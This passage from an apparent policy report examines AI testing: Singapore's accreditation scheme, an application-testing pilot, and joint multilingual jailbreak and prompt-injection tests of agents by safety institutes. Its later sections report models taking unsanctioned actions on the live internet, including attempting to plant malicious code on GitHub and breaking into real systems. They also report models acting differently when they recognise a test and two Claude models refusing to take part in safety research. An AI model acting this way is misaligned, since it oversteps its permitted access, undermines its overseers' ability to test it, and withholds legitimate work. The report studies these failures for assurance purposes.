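IMDA and the foundation have partly answered this. In an early description, IMDA said that AI Verify does not guarantee that a tested system "will be completely safe". The AI Verify Foundation warns that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". It adds that an assessment doesn't cover new risks, differences in how a company deploys the system, or changes made after the test. The buyer remains responsible for accepting the risk. The starter kits are voluntary,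 and IMDA plans to revise them as methods improve. Because accreditation expires every year, the foundation can hold firms to newer criteria.

These are good precautions, but they don't fully answer the objection. A procurement manager may read the warnings, but a patient using a clinic's chatbot almost certainly won't. Yet the foundation promises that "end users will have greater confidence" in systems that accredited firms have tested. A voluntary scheme can also become compulsory in practice if large buyers insist on it. Choy would presumably welcome that, having told the April meeting that "impact is measured by adoption".

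The yearly renewal is more useful than the disclaimers because it gives the foundation a regular chance to drop a bad method. To discover first that a method is bad, the foundation could compare accredited firms' reports with the failures companies later see in use, which is another reason to want the incident reporting Lee asked for.

Without accreditation, however, companies would have to buy tests of unknown quality or take the developer's word. A buyer who reads the scope of the test and the uncertainty in the result is probably better off with the programme. The danger is greatest for people who see only that an accredited firm tested the product.

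### Research and funding

Standards can settle disagreements about procedure, but filling gaps in knowledge takes research. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a scientific meeting in Singapore in April 2025, sets out an agenda for that research. It builds on an international safety report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments, and it divides the research into assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

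Most of the work on testing comes under risk assessment. The contributors ask for better ways to measure AI systems' impact, for precise and repeatable measurements, and for research to help third parties carry out audits. All three would strengthen the case for basing trust on testing. Repeatable measurements, for instance, would let a second tester confirm a result, and better audit methods would let outsiders do more than read a company's report.

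Roy Choudhury (2026) reported in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* that more than 100 scientists and other participants from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to update the agenda. IMDA organised the meeting. The update, due in the second half of 2026, was to give more attention to agents and to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It was also to add a fourth area, societal resilience, meaning how well institutions and communities cope when AI systems fail or people misuse them. This addition is sensible because even much better tests will miss some failures.

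At the May meeting, Teo also asked researchers for AI systems that are "easier to test, easier to monitor", which is a different approach from improving the tests. For example, an agent that keeps a complete and readable record of its actions would be easier to assess by almost any method.

It is unclear how much Singapore spends on the science of testing. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) calls for faster investment in safety research to keep up with commercial progress in AI, but gives no figure. Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for projects under the Consensus without naming the donors or the amounts. The clearest public sum is S$70 million for a national programme on language models that began in December 2023. IMDA lists testing tools among the programme's research topics, but the programme's main purposes are to train researchers and build a model for Southeast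 Asia. Neither that sum nor the Digital Trust Centre's S$50 million grant shows how much goes to the science of testing.

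## What do recent tests show about how mature the science is?

### Testing companies' applications

Companies in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran in 2025, complained most often that good test questions were hard to find. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications. Nine were in full use, seven were available to a limited group of users, and one was still in testing. Each organisation had to use an outside tester, who had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it.

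Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating relevant test data. Most had few historical records, and only five used public benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. Ten simulated unusual but plausible requests, and nine used questions specific to the application. Deciding what to test took so long that most firms ran only a few hundred test cases.

Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". The hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to read the results, which required people who knew the field. For example, faithfulness, a common measure, can mean that the source document supports the chatbot's answer, or only that the document doesn't contradict it. An answer with an invented but plausible detail fails under the first meaning but may pass under the second. Experts also had to write the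 correct answers, check the automated marking and decide what to do about failures. The Straits Times quoted Shameek Kundu, then head of the foundation, as saying that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust".

Language models marked answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the pilot report's text and table differ by one), and people marked them in about as many. Most testers who used a model as judge checked its marking extensively against people's. IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results. That may have made companies more willing to take part, but it means the pilot can't show how many faults the testers found or how often the model judges were wrong.

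The pilot also can't show whether two firms would reach the same verdict on the same application. Two applications had more than one tester, but at Changi Airport, for instance, one firm attacked the chatbot while the other simulated different kinds of users. Participants asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome, so they evidently couldn't count on such agreement yet.

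Some of the weakness was in basic statistics. IMDA wrongly estimated how many prompts it takes to catch a rare failure, and the same estimate had already appeared in the pilot report, in a guest column by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. Introductory statistics textbooks cover the correct calculation, so training and review could fix this uneven practice without any new science.

### A hospital's medical summaries

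Changi General Hospital in Singapore had one of the applications that were easier to test. The application reads a patient's medical reports, picks out the key facts and recommends follow-up checks based on an established guideline. The hospital worried that it would get facts or recommendations wrong. The tester, Softserve, could use historical patient records, but they needed new annotations before a program could score the application against them.

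Softserve began by comparing the final output with a medical expert's answer, and could use a language model to score the quality of the summary. Such a score can hide a serious mistake if it gives every fact equal weight. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy report, where a wrong number of polyps may make the summary useless even if everything else is right.

Softserve therefore added two checks inside the application. It compared the facts the application had extracted with the expert's list. It also ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed set of rules, to see what recommendation should follow. Ordinary scripts did both checks, so neither depended on a language model's judgement.

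To illustrate what the extra checks add, suppose a patient had three polyps. The guideline calls for another examination after one year if a patient had three or more, and after five years if the patient had one or two.

| Polyps the application extracts | Follow-up it recommends | Where the fault lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 year | No fault |
| 3 | 5 years | Applying the guideline |
| 2 | 5 years | Reading the report |
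| 2 | 1 year | Both, and the errors cancel out |

A tester who looked only at the recommendation would pass the last case, although the application made two mistakes. In the middle two cases, the tester would see the same wrong recommendation and not know which part to repair.

This method takes more work and relies on a guideline with fixed rules. Many applications in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox have no such guideline. The sandbox's 30 applications up to May 2026 came from 12 countries or territories, according to the AI Verify Foundation. These 30 probably include the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13.

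The hospital returned with a different application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. Another company tested accounting software that uses autonomous agents, and MangaChat tested a chatbot that gives children and young people emotional support. A tester can check a drug dose against a guideline, but judging a reply to an anxious child first requires experts to agree on what a good reply would be, and they may disagree.

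### Joint tests in ten languages

Governments' AI safety institutes also test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint exercises. Lee is a named contributor to the two most recent, one on languages and one on agents.

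For the language exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. A third model marked the answers, and then people at the participating institutes marked them too.

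Human markers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in most languages were slightly worse than those in English, but the pattern depended on the kind of harm. The models did worst on jailbreaks, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, answers in English were worse than those in other languages, with an acceptable rate about 8 percentage points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other. A company therefore can't estimate results in other languages by testing in English and subtracting a few points.

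The judge model disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. For comparison, the gap between the two tested models' averages was 11.4 points. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, the user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model recommended legal advice but also explained what the test would need, and only the human marker objected.

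Canada's team found a different problem in Cantonese. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The team applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the supposedly harmful request was lawful. This illustrates Lee's point about testing in context, because even with a perfect translation, the answer counted as correct would still have been wrong.

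### Joint tests of agents

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found agents harder to test than chatbots. In the institutes' exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led the work on hacking.

Singapore's part used two models, 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hostile instruction. A third group of tasks was innocent but risky, such as sending information to someone who shared a name with other contacts.

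The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. Those scores are poor, but not every failure meant the agent had done harm. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in execution failures.

A model could also appear safe because it was not competent enough to do harm. On the leakage tasks, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that this was because the model was worse at carrying out unsafe instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. A single overall pass rate hides these differences, and France's team recommended examining each type of task separately.

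Marking was harder too. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. One judge detected that an agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal. The judges were usually too lenient, but for Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers, so correcting for leniency in every language would make the Mandarin results less accurate.

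People did not always agree either. Some tasks raised questions with no obvious right answer, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. In the same report, Canada's team puts the larger model's overall pass rate in English at 57.1% and France's team at 60%, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable cases differently.

With only 156 tasks, a 57% score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way from chance alone. The larger model scored 47.4% in Farsi, and the gap of almost 10 points could be due to chance if the two sets of tasks were separate samples. But they are translations of the same tasks, so comparing the results task by task might give a clearer answer.

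The hacking tests avoided the problem of judgement because a program could check whether the agent had found a hidden piece of text. Three institutes ran two other models on 79 tasks from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts at each. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. With the standard prompt, one model solved about 68% of Intercode and about 11% of Cybench. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the limit on how much text the agent could process barely helped.

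But some of the tasks were broken. The instructions for one gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the test environment evidently blocked, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of problems like these in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. More capable agents might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

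The write-up is inconsistent about the effect of temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random when raised. According to the detailed analysis, raising it hurt Model E but not Model F, but the list of recommendations reverses the two. The advice to tune such settings for each model before testing is sound either way.

### Tests of the most advanced models

A further problem is that more capable models may recognise a test. There were hints of this in the joint exercise. In English alone, the larger agent showed at least two signs of recognising that its environment was simulated, and the smaller one showed at least five. One agent invented a false identity as requested, but also advised people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

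AISI's *Incident Report* describes a much more serious problem in July 2026, when AISI was testing models' hacking skills with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In the technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to get malicious code into a real project. These attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

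Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI thinks this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. The testers had also assumed that a model trained to behave well wouldn't need to be told not to manipulate people. So the test exposed a real fault in the model that it wasn't designed to find.

In October AISI published a follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. A company deploying these models needs to know whether they are better behaved in general or only when they suspect a test, and the replay doesn't show which.

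Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. When Anthropic recreated the incidents, the models took harmful actions only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. Recognising a test might therefore make a model behave better or worse, so testers can't just adjust the score in one direction.

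The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It came across the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence that those records contain no others like them, but the first search alone would have given Anthropic the wrong count.

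METR has also reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) judged this conclusion probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence unless the same methods would have found a high risk in a dangerous model. The reviewers' main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable.

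Anthropic concedes part of this in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues also had limits. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but even with more access it still disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant, and thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

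### Faults fixed and results repeated

Testing is more useful when it finds a specific fault, because developers can then try a remedy. In the joint exercise on agents, Canada's team ran the Farsi prompts through Granite Guardian, a small model that screens for harmful content. It flagged all the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leakage prompts, so a company could use it to stop many attacks before they reached the agent. However, many of the leakage tasks began with an innocent request. A filter that flags nearly everything would probably block a lot of legitimate work, so the company would need to measure false alarms before using it.

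The institutes also corrected their methods. In the exercise on agents, they rewrote the judges' instructions after finding that a successful outcome could still count as a failure. They kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet because people in the language exercise had complained that seeing the verdicts might influence the marking. If seeing them did influence it, the language exercise understated how often people and judges disagree, and the higher disagreement in the agent exercise may partly reflect better procedure.

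Several results held up when the institutes repeated or varied a test. Singapore's team ran the language test three times in English and twice in Japanese and judged the results consistent, though it gave no figures. In the fraud and leakage tests, the larger model beat the smaller one in all nine languages, even though different institutes did the marking. South Korea's team reran the larger model at 11 temperature settings, five times each, and found no significant change with either judge. The judges also tended to be lenient in both exercises, which used different models and tasks.

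Testers can make some comparisons with confidence, at least between two quite different models on the same tasks. They also know a good deal about procedure. People should check the judges, read the transcripts and make sure the tasks are solvable, and when testing agents they need to repeat each task. On Intercode, one model solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and for the other model the figure was 57%. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts is a useful starting point for similar tasks.

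Fully independent repetition is rarer. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya contributed new fraud tasks and the Kiswahili translation to the exercise on agents, but there is no record of it running a model, and it is unclear whether it could have repeated the work alone. Other institutes ran variations, which is a weaker check than a separate team repeating the whole exercise from the published instructions.

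How well a score predicts behaviour outside the test is much less settled. Anthropic found some encouraging evidence when it ran evaluations of the habits seen in its incidents, such as recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the incidents, did unusually badly. But Anthropic chose those evaluations after the incidents, when it knew what to look for. Predicting an incident in advance would be a harder and more convincing test.

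Test results are least settled when they show no problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. The refusals are well established because anyone with the transcripts can see them. The lack of confirmed sabotage is reassuring only to the extent that the test would have elicited sabotage and the researchers would have recognised it.
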